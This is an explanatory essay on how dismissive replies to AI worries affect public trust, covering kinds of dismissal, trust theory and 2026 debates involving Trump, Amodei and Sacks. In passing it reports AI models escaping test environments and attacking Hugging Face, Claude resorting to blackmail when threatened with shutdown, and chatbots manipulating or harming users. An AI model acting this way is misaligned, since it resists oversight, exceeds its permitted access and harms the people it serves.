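# How dismissive messaging toward people worried about AI affects public trust

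## What counts as dismissing a worry about AI, and what is meant by trust?

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many people have said they worry that artificial intelligence will take their jobs, harm their children, help criminals and propagandists, escape human control or even cause human extinction. Company leaders, commentators and officials have answered some of these worries with arguments and dismissed others. Researchers have seldom tested directly whether dismissing people's worries damages trust or drives worried people out of the debate. Direct evidence would come from a study that gives worried people either a dismissive or a respectful reply about AI and then measures their trust. Most existing evidence is either indirect, meaning research on AI and public opinion that lacks some part of that design, or by analogy from older work on vaccines, food safety and climate.

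People who worry about AI have different concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that American and British respondents were far more concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. Experts also differ in which risks concern them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), specialists picked the three kinds of risk that concerned them most, and only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

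### One question, several replies

Suppose a woman at a public meeting asks an AI company's spokesman, "Could one of these systems start acting against the people who run it, and could anyone stop it?"

He might say, "I doubt it. Our systems need a person's approval before they touch anything outside the test network. An outside team spent a month trying to get round that, and here is their report." He has disagreed with her, but she can ask who the outside team was, or point out that a system might behave well in a test and badly afterwards. If he says "Oh, come on, it's a chatbot", he gives her nothing to respond to except his tone.

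The second reply is a dismissive message, meaning one that rejects a worry, or the person who holds it, without answering the reasons given. Such messages take at least six forms, most of which closely resemble a fair reply.

| Form | Invented example | What would turn it into an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | "That is never going to happen." | A reason why it cannot happen |
| Deflationary description (AI as something simple and familiar) | "It's just autocomplete." | An account of why a system of that kind could not do the harm she fears |
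| Delegitimising label (a name that marks someone as not worth hearing) | "You sound like one of the doomers." | Dropping the label and starting again |
| Motive attribution (the warning is a bid for money, attention or favourable regulation) | "They only say that to raise money." | Evidence of the motive, and a reply to the argument as well |
| "This distracts from real problems" | "Biased hiring software is the real issue." | Evidence that attention to one risk takes attention from the other |
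| Reassurance without evidence | "We take safety very seriously and it's all under control." | Something she can check |

Labels are the least defensible form of dismissal. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, uses a theory of argument that treats a discussion as a joint attempt to settle a disagreement "on the merits", by testing reasons. Its freedom rule forbids either side from preventing the other from putting forward a view or questioning one. Attacking a speaker as ignorant or stupid breaks that rule because it excludes her as a serious partner before the discussion has started. In experiments with two colleagues, Garssen found that ordinary people consistently judged such attacks unreasonable, and further checks suggested that they objected to the bad argument rather than the rudeness. These findings apply to worries about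 AI only by analogy. The participants judged short, clear-cut exchanges, and they rated reasonableness, which is quite different from trust.

Garssen asks why people so often let personal attacks pass in real life, and suggests it is because the attacks resemble a legitimate move. If someone says "believe me, I'm an expert", then "you have never worked in this field" is a fair challenge. But the woman at the meeting claimed no expertise and only asked a question, so saying the same thing to her is a way of shutting her up.

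Logic textbooks call motive attribution the circumstantial *ad hominem*, which *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes as alleging a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias behind someone's position. It can be legitimate, as when courts ask whether a witness has something to gain. The motive need not be money. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from the AI risk debate, includes one that traces talk of extinction to male status anxiety and another that traces the fear to fiction. Either might correctly explain where a worry came from, but the worry may still be justified.

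"This distracts from real problems" is the hardest form to classify, because it is essentially a factual claim and many who make it are worried about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a structured argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk (a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse of human prospects) has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from harms AI is causing now.

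Swoboda and colleagues think both premises are weak. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that the success of ChatGPT caused both the funding and the fear. The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so that whatever one risk gains another loses, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Readers therefore have good reason to check the argument, and they can, because it is set out step by step.

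### Being dismissive and being wrong

None of the six forms determines who is right about the risk. Someone who laughs while telling a man that his spell-checker is not plotting against him is dismissive but correct. The courteous spokesman with the outside team's report may be relying on a bad test.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* for calling worries about extinction "fearmongering" and hinting at a conjuror's trick to draw attention elsewhere. He says explicitly that he is not taking a side on the risk itself. His historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, launched in January 1986. The evening before, engineers warned against launching because cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. One NASA official replied that he was "appalled" by their recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him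 to wait until April. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven crew.

Price also argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats even that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species. So a spokesman who says that catastrophe is "very unlikely" has not given a sufficient answer, because the phrase could cover any of these figures.

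The obvious objection is that a sufficiently terrible imagined outcome would then forbid almost anything. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. A sceptic may well reject that reply, since the two sides dispute both the probabilities and the expertise. The definition of a dismissive message does not depend on Price's reply, because the only test is whether the speaker engaged with the reasons for the worry.

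### Trust, and the things people confuse with it

The most useful account of trust here comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not you can monitor or control them. It rests on how you perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do right by you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity includes honesty, but also means holding to principles you find acceptable and acting as promised. People also differ in how ready they are to trust anyone at all.

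Perceived competence, goodwill and integrity can change separately, and a dismissive reply might well raise one while lowering another. Saying "It's just autocomplete" with assurance could make a spokesman seem knowledgeable but indifferent to what happens to the woman who asked. If she later learns that he had seen worrying test results, she will doubt his integrity too. This example is conjecture, but it shows why a survey with a single question about trust can miss such differences. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have had much chance to observe goodwill, and that goodwill matters more as time passes. They built the model for two identifiable parties inside an organisation, so applying it to the public and a large company is an assumption, though a common one.

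Trust also depends on what someone is being trusted to do. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says the sensible response to "Do you trust elementary school teachers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the property of deserving to be relied on. Victims of fraud trust someone who is untrustworthy. O'Neill gives the example of the investors who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, and concludes that more trust is a stupid thing to aim at unless it goes to the trustworthy. This distinction matters for interpreting almost any result about messages, because if a soothing statement raises trust in a careless company, the people it soothed are worse off. Misplaced distrust can also be harmful.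 *From tools to thieves* (2025) notes that people who trust AI products too little miss benefits, while those who trust them too much over-rely on them.

Engagement means willingness to discuss an issue, look for information, take part in consultations or act politically. It can rise as trust falls. For example, a woman who leaves a meeting disgusted may write to her representative that night. Taking part doesn't prove trust either. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative or when someone else will punish bad behaviour. They also show that predictability isn't enough for trust, using the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Nobody will risk bringing him bad news because they can predict how he will react.

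Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a person has a rightful place in a debate, or that an institution has the right to decide. Someone can think a regulator made a poor decision and still accept that the regulator had the right to make it. Delegitimising labels are directed at this belief more than at trust. Calling someone a "doomer" mainly implies that she shouldn't be given a hearing, and implies very little about whether she has her facts right.

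It also matters whom or what people trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked separately about trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, while people who trusted the companies or the technology more were less likely to. Averaging the three would have hidden both patterns. Trust in the people who warn about AI is a fourth kind, and a dismissive label or an accusation about their motives could lower it without raising trust in AI companies.

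Trust in a product differs from the other kinds of trust. Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance, because an owner whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed but hasn't been betrayed. Someone who says she trusts a chatbot may mean only that she expects correct answers, or she may be thinking of the company behind it. An executive who describes an AI product in deflationary terms could therefore make people more comfortable using it but less inclined to believe the executive.

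### What each kind of study can show

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign the message each participant sees. The small share of experiments limits what anyone can conclude about the effects of messaging.

A poll can show how many people distrust AI companies and, if repeated, whether the number is growing, but it cannot show why. If people who have heard an executive mock AI fears trust the industry less, the mockery may have lowered their trust, or people who already disliked the industry may be the ones who follow such stories. Asking them directly does not solve this problem. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people asked how something changed their view often report the view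 they hold instead of the change in it.

A focus group is a guided conversation among a handful of people. It is good for finding out how a message sounds to them, for instance that "don't worry" came across as "don't ask". But so few people cannot represent a country, and they influence one another as they talk.

In a simple message test, people read a draft and rate how convincing it is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) found such ratings valuable in early research and where real effects are hard to measure, but left open whether a high rating causes a real effect and how much bias is involved. People who already agree with a message, for instance, tend to find it convincing. Some message tests also assign the drafts at random and measure attitudes afterwards, so they are effectively survey experiments.

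Random assignment breaks the link between what people read and what they were like beforehand. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in their politics, their worries and their existing trust, as well as in traits nobody measured. If trust afterwards averages 4.1 out of 10 among those who read a dismissive reply and 4.9 among those who read a respectful one (invented figures), the estimated difference between the replies' effects is 0.8 points, subject to random error. This comparison can't show whether the dismissive reply lowered trust or the respectful one raised it. Showing that requires a third group that reads no reply.

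Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a consistent *New York Times* style. In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the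 third and largest experiment.

That is fairly good evidence against distraction in individual readers. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it does not show what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' agendas, where a trade-off seems more plausible. The evidence on dismissal itself is indirect. The experiments tested a claim that people use to dismiss fears of extinction, but no participant had a worry dismissed, and the researchers did not measure trust in a speaker.

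## Who has dismissed worries about AI, and for what reasons?

The people who have dismissed worries about AI since 2023 include investors, computer scientists, the head of a chip company, an American president, and critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They agree on little else. Some think the fear is false, while others think that fear itself does damage or that the people spreading it stand to gain. Many also argue their case, so the same speaker can dismiss a worry in one sentence and answer it in the next.

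### "It's not alive"

In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. About a week later Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI start-ups, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He also asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI were proposing and what would prove them wrong.

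The question about testing is the better of his two points. If nothing that happens in a laboratory could lower someone's estimate of the danger, no company can satisfy her, however careful it is. But anyone who says that people control AI should also be able to say what losing control would look like. A small-scale loss of control happened in July 2026. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), OpenAI reported that some of its experimental models had escaped their secure test environments, got onto the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. The attack was far less serious than extinction, but it shows that software can escape its makers' control without being alive.

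Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave more technical reasons. He told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that they were "complete B.S." He thought that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that chatbots, which learn by predicting words, had no real grasp of the physical world and could not plan. Because nobody had invented human-level AI, he compared asking how to make it safe to asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, which engineers eventually did.

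The comparison with jets is a good answer to someone who thinks disaster is certain. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, and people who fear extinction think there would be no second attempt. LeCun's point about planning is also dated, since he was describing the systems of 2023 and 2024, not models that can coordinate an attack.

### The price of being afraid

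Andreessen also thought that fear of AI would do harm. He expected AI to improve medicine, science and education, and in a second essay that October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, had it been built, were "a form of murder".

The argument from lost benefits is weak without the earlier claim that the danger is false or minute, as some invented figures show. Suppose AI would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, and a pause delays it by two years. The pause would then lead to 200,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With eight billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. Someone who thinks the chance is zero will count only the deaths from the delay. A sceptic can fairly reply, as with Price's argument about tiny probabilities, that nobody knows how to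 measure a change of 1 in 40,000.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, has an argument against pessimism about AI that doesn't require the risk to be zero. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" and were scaring people away from the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. If so, pessimism would bring about some of what the pessimists fear. Share prices slipped in September 2026 when investors thought building might slow, which slightly supports the claim that pessimism deters investment. It doesn't show that companies spend less on safety when people are frightened, and they might well spend more.

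Another reason given for dismissing worries about AI is competition with China. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, and Trump and his allies have used the same argument since it reached the White House. The strongest version is that if the United States slows down and China does not, the dangerous systems will be built anyway, and a government that Americans trust even less will own them. On this view, a warning about AI could be correct and still be a bad reason for one country to stop.

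### Suspicion from both sides

Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle to explain why companies might welcome regulation. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen counted people who sincerely believed in an AI catastrophe among the Baptists. The bootleggers were executives who would make more money if regulation kept new competitors out. These executives could benefit without anyone lying, and he thought the bootleggers usually got what they wanted.

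The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who distrust AI executives, argued in *Scientific American* in August 2023, and at greater length in their book *The AI Con* (2025), that extinction talk is hype. In their view, a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is enormously powerful. They describe chatbots as machines that produce plausible text without understanding it, but they don't tell people to relax. They want the public to worry about wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and about the companies responsible. People who share those worries will feel supported, but those who fear losing control of AI will take the argument to mean that they have fallen for marketing.

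By September 2026, the suspicion that fears about AI were being orchestrated had spread across American politics. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the newest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. In the same fortnight, Jim Stewartson, a commentator fiercely hostile to Trump, wrote about the psyops of a "Chatbot Industrial Complex". His *No, Chatbots Are Not Going to Kill Us* (2026) called the panic "deliberately induced" and "pure science fiction", but granted that there were "lots of things to be concerned about with AI".

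The two men used nearly the same words but blamed people on opposite sides. They can hardly both be right about who was behind the panic, and quite possibly nobody was, since OpenAI's own report of the Hugging Face attack would have alarmed people anyway. Accusations about motive also apply to the people making them. Andreessen invests in AI and Huang's company sells the chips, so if profit discredits Amodei's warnings, it should discredit their optimism too.

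### The "Hoax Buster" posts

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports his two main reasons, that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that weekend that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk also supported Amodei.

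Reporters asked Trump about it in Ireland on the Sunday. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But he also said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", and that whoever won at AI would win. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder. He said "we don't need everybody to panic right now", but he accepted that there was something to fix and wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and a meeting with industry leaders.

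On Monday 14 September Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social, his social network. "I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax," he wrote, meaning the idea that AI would destroy the world and that robots would march into cities. He said it was "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". The posts contained most of the forms of dismissal at once:

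- He denied the danger flatly, calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax.
- For labels he chose "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", which RTL Today reports that he applied to opponents of the technology.
- He attacked motives by alleging a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and by accusing Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'".
- His reassurance was himself. The only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a post that Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted as his third rebuff to safety rules in as many days.

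That same day Trump called Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over". The two men agreed there was too much alarm about AI.

One of Trump's reasons for dismissing the worries was that rules would help China overtake the United States. He also called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the danger doesn't exist. The passages that ABC News, RTL Today and Stan quote show worried readers what Trump thought of Amodei, but none of them addresses Amodei's argument about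 the swarm or explains why an attack larger than the one on Hugging Face could not happen.

Trump gave little evidence for his claims about China. He wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan notes that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered the country's security, and Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reports that both China and Europe were calling for guardrails. These statements make it harder to claim, as Trump had, that only China was pleased by the warnings about AI. They don't refute him, because the minister was worried about foreign powers using AI against China, and a government can fear a technology while racing to build it.

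In Washington, others answered along party lines. Vice President JD Vance and Johnson backed Trump, and Democrats called on Congress to act. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called the same day for urgent action against "unprecedented risks". Two days later, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in *The New Republic*. Noah's position shows that people can distrust those who warn about a risk without dismissing the risk.

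### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump softened his behaviour before he softened his argument. Kitson (2026) reports in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* that Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, two weeks after mocking him, but continued to oppose a slowdown because of China. Two days after the dinner, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By late October, a new government body called the Super Intelligence Force was working out how companies should report incidents.

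The clearest change in tone came in Trump's interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November. Asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position". Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

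A danger has to exist before anyone can manage it, so this is a real retreat from "hoax". The retreat is smaller than the headlines suggest, because Trump had said "we can put guardrails" in Ireland the day before the posts, and his condition about China never changed. Reuters found it unclear how strong the safeguards would be. His reasons for softening are also unclear. The Republicans had lost both the House and the Senate five days before the broadcast, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), so any new law would soon need Democratic votes. The meetings with company leaders may have influenced him, or he may simply have been calmer in an interview than on Truth Social.

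### When the warning comes from the company

The warnings about AI that were dismissed in 2026 often came from the people who build it, and some politicians wanted them to stop talking. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei in October to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) includes this among several similar complaints. Lawmakers told Curi that company leaders swung between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance, and that this made a difficult debate about regulation worse. They have a point about the mixed message. OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed a slowdown, yet its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has spoken of "doomers".

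Officials' more specific complaint against Anthropic was that Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told the government on 8 October and published an account the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. The complaint concerns Anthropic's candour, which is part of trustworthiness, but not whether Amodei was right about swarms. If anything, the incidents made his worry more plausible.

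On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei published a second essay. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that shares its makers' aims, "may also be beyond our control". VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe both documents in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and suggest that "maybe we should believe them". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added one sentence of comment, saying that perhaps the companies just wanted regulation to "cement their market position and block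 new competitors".

Sacks made the same accusation but gave a reason. He called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, especially labs that sell a single family of models, while businesses that run many small custom models could not. If an audit cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of a large company's $10 billion in sales, but all of a start-up's $10 million.

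People can check Sacks's argument, and it would be a serious objection to a badly drafted law even if all of Amodei's warning were true. Its force depends largely on whether the rules would apply to small models. Exempting them might meet his objection, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards. Sacks's argument is about who would bear the burden of the rules and doesn't address the worry that AI could escape control.

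Sacks's argument also fits poorly with what Trump had written in September. Trump asked, as a taunt, when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he was right about the cost, the warnings look more sincere, because people trying to get rich rarely lobby for rules that would ruin them. Sacks, by contrast, thinks the companies would benefit. The two men were discussing different proposals eleven weeks apart, but their arguments would contradict each other if applied to the same plan.

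Actions that hurt a company's own business are better evidence of its motives than its statements. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Bender and Hanna's theory of hype fits a company that talks about danger and carries on as before better than it fits one that delays its own products. Six weeks is a short delay, though, and a firm might accept it to win favourable rules or a good reputation. Motives can also be mixed, since Amodei may believe everything he says and still prefer the kind of law that Anthropic can afford to follow.

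### An optimist's advice

Andrew Ng, who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, is as enthusiastic about AI as almost anyone quoted here, but he thinks dismissing the public is a mistake. His letter *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* starts with surveys by Edelman, a public relations firm, and the Pew Research Center. Edelman found that 49% of Americans reject the growing use of AI and 17% embrace it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. Ng tells his colleagues to "take this seriously and not dismiss it".

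Some of his reasons are practical. People who distrust AI are slow to use it, protesters stopped Google from building a data centre in Indiana, and angry voters may bring about laws that hold the technology back. But he also says the industry has to be "genuinely worthy of trust", which is a different aim from being trusted. He mentions artists who fear that AI will devalue their work, students facing a hard job market, and parents whose children get harmful advice from chatbots. He admits he doesn't know how to solve all of these problems.

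Ng is much less patient with the fear of extinction. He blames it largely on AI companies that compare their products to nuclear weapons to make them seem powerful, and he suspects some of them of wanting laws that would hold back open-source rivals. Andreessen and Sacks question motives in much the same way. Ng also offers some evidence. In one widely reported test, Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with being shut down. Ng objects that skilled researchers had worked hard to corner it into doing so, which many news reports left out. Someone frightened by those reports would find this useful, but would also see that Ng regards such fear as harm the industry has done to itself. His letter offers that reader much less than it offers the worried parents.

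## Does calling a chatbot "just a search engine" reassure people?

A parent who worries about what a chatbot might tell her son may hear that it is "just autocomplete" or "just a search engine". Both descriptions are meant to suggest that there is little to fear.

Since soon after ChatGPT came out, people have answered worries about AI by playing down what chatbots do. On 15 March, an article in Fortune (2023) called worries about sentient machines "groundless" as far as language models were concerned, because ChatGPT and its rivals were "sophisticated sentence completion applications – nothing more, nothing less". That August, Hetzner (2023) reported Michio Kaku's similar view in *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*, and CTV News' *AI fears overblown?* adds that Kaku thought the public's anxiety misguided. More recently, Edesess (2026) argued in *Profound confusion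 vexes AI ‘doomers’* that chatbots produce the words most likely to follow a prompt, and that people who understand this will see that the answers are "not inherently dangerous".

Web and news searches, though not exhaustive, found no named person who had called a chatbot "just a search engine" to reassure someone. The comparison itself is common. For *From tools to thieves*, researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp asked about 12,000 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and 9% of the answers likened it to a search engine. Only tools and brains came up more often. One person wrote that it was as "if google pretended to be a human". But these people were answering a survey question, so they had no reason to reassure anyone.

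### Search engines, language models and agents

Suppose a man wants to cancel his gym membership. A search engine can find the gym's cancellation page because programs called crawlers have already followed links around the web and copied the pages they found, and other programs have built an index from the copies. When he types a few words, the search engine looks them up in the index, ranks the matching pages by factors such as how many other sites link to them, and shows him a list. Somebody else wrote each page, and he can usually see who before he relies on it.

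A language model can write someone a cancellation letter that did not exist before. Its makers start with billions of adjustable numbers and an enormous amount of text. Given the opening of a passage, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of predictions, the numbers capture many patterns in text, from spelling to the usual terms of a contract. The makers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people prefer and, in newer models, answers that pass an automatic check, such as computer code that runs correctly.

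When the man asks for his letter, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Dear Sir or", nearly all the probability goes to "Madam". The procedure doesn't guarantee that the clause the letter relies on is in his contract.

An agent is a language model connected to a program that can act. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and an email account, with instructions for using each one. If the model writes the command for opening a page, the program opens it and adds its contents to the model's text. The model then predicts what should come next, which may be another command. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or somebody stops it. An agent could log in to the gym's website, send the letter and cancel the monthly payment.

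The three also fail in different ways. A bad search gives the man the wrong page, a bad letter cites a rule the gym never had, and an agent might cancel his rent payment by mistake.

Search engines have changed too. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions retrieval-augmented generation as a prominent theme at a research conference. In this method, software searches first and then gives the results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Google now puts AI-written answers above its links, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites a market analysis in which about 60% of informational Google searches triggered one. Anyone who calls a chatbot "just a search engine" is therefore comparing it to a product that increasingly uses a language model to write answers, as a chatbot does.

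### Why "it only predicts text" doesn't settle the matter

Calling a chatbot "just a search engine" is partly right, and if a chatbot tells you it loves you, it helps to know how it chose the words. Edesess discusses Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its "dark desires". The chatbot declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Edesess points out that romance novels are full of such speeches and that the model had learned from similar text. That explanation is reasonable, and much better than supposing the chatbot was in love.

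Edesess then goes too far by saying the chatbot "did precisely what it was designed to do". That is true if "designed" refers to the training, which rewarded likely text, but false if it refers to Microsoft's intentions, because the company didn't want its chatbot to try to break up a user's marriage. People who worry about misaligned AI worry about this gap between what training produces and what the makers intended. Edesess also says that understanding the training makes the answers predictable. But predicting an answer is much harder than explaining it afterwards, and by his own account Microsoft couldn't even tell Roose what had happened.

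His article also mentions a teenager who took his own life after a chatbot, which was predicting text too, encouraged him to. Text can harm the person who reads it, and an agent's text can also include commands that other software carries out. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were producing text, one token at a time. "It only predicts text" describes how a system works, but whether the system can do harm also depends on how capable it is and what it is connected to.

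In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2023) made a similar distinction long before that attack. He thought catastrophic risk worth worrying about because AI and robots affect the world directly and are vulnerable to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of the same kind at once. Neither reason depends on whether the machine has feelings or understands anything. Schneier was not an alarmist, and he expected to see new security risks coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that merely annoying machines would come before belligerent ones. On that view, the Hugging Face attack is an early warning that leaves time to act.

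Calling AI "a tool" has the same weakness. *Anti-'Terminator'* (Colton and Murray, 2023) reports that on 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told journalists to think of AI as a "tool" and not a "creature", after one asked how soon it might become self-aware. Later that month he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These positions are consistent, because tools can be dangerous, and he evidently didn't think that being a tool made AI safe.

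A tool also needs a careful owner. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) describes a hypothetical system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and suggests that many people might use it anyway. If 69 owners took that gamble independently, the chance that at least one system escaped would be about 50%. A sceptic can say that the real risk is far lower than 1%, or zero, but would need to argue for that figure, because calling the system a tool doesn't establish it.

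A study from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt offers a better reason for calm. The researchers found that ChatGPT could not acquire new skills without human help, according to GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* Other researchers can test that finding, and it addresses the fear that a chatbot will quietly teach itself to be dangerous. It does less to address the fear that a company will train a more capable model or give an existing one new tools. The University of Bath's *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025) argues for calm without treating text prediction as trivial. It says that writing the next step of a recipe takes some "understanding" of the dish and the earlier steps, and that a model trained this way on text from across the internet can acquire extensive knowledge.

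### What happens when people hear different descriptions

A weak argument can still reassure people, and there is some reason to expect the way something is described to affect how they respond. *From tools to thieves* summarises earlier experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a "beast" leaned towards punishment. These experiments are only an analogy, because they were about crime and policy, not AI and reassurance.

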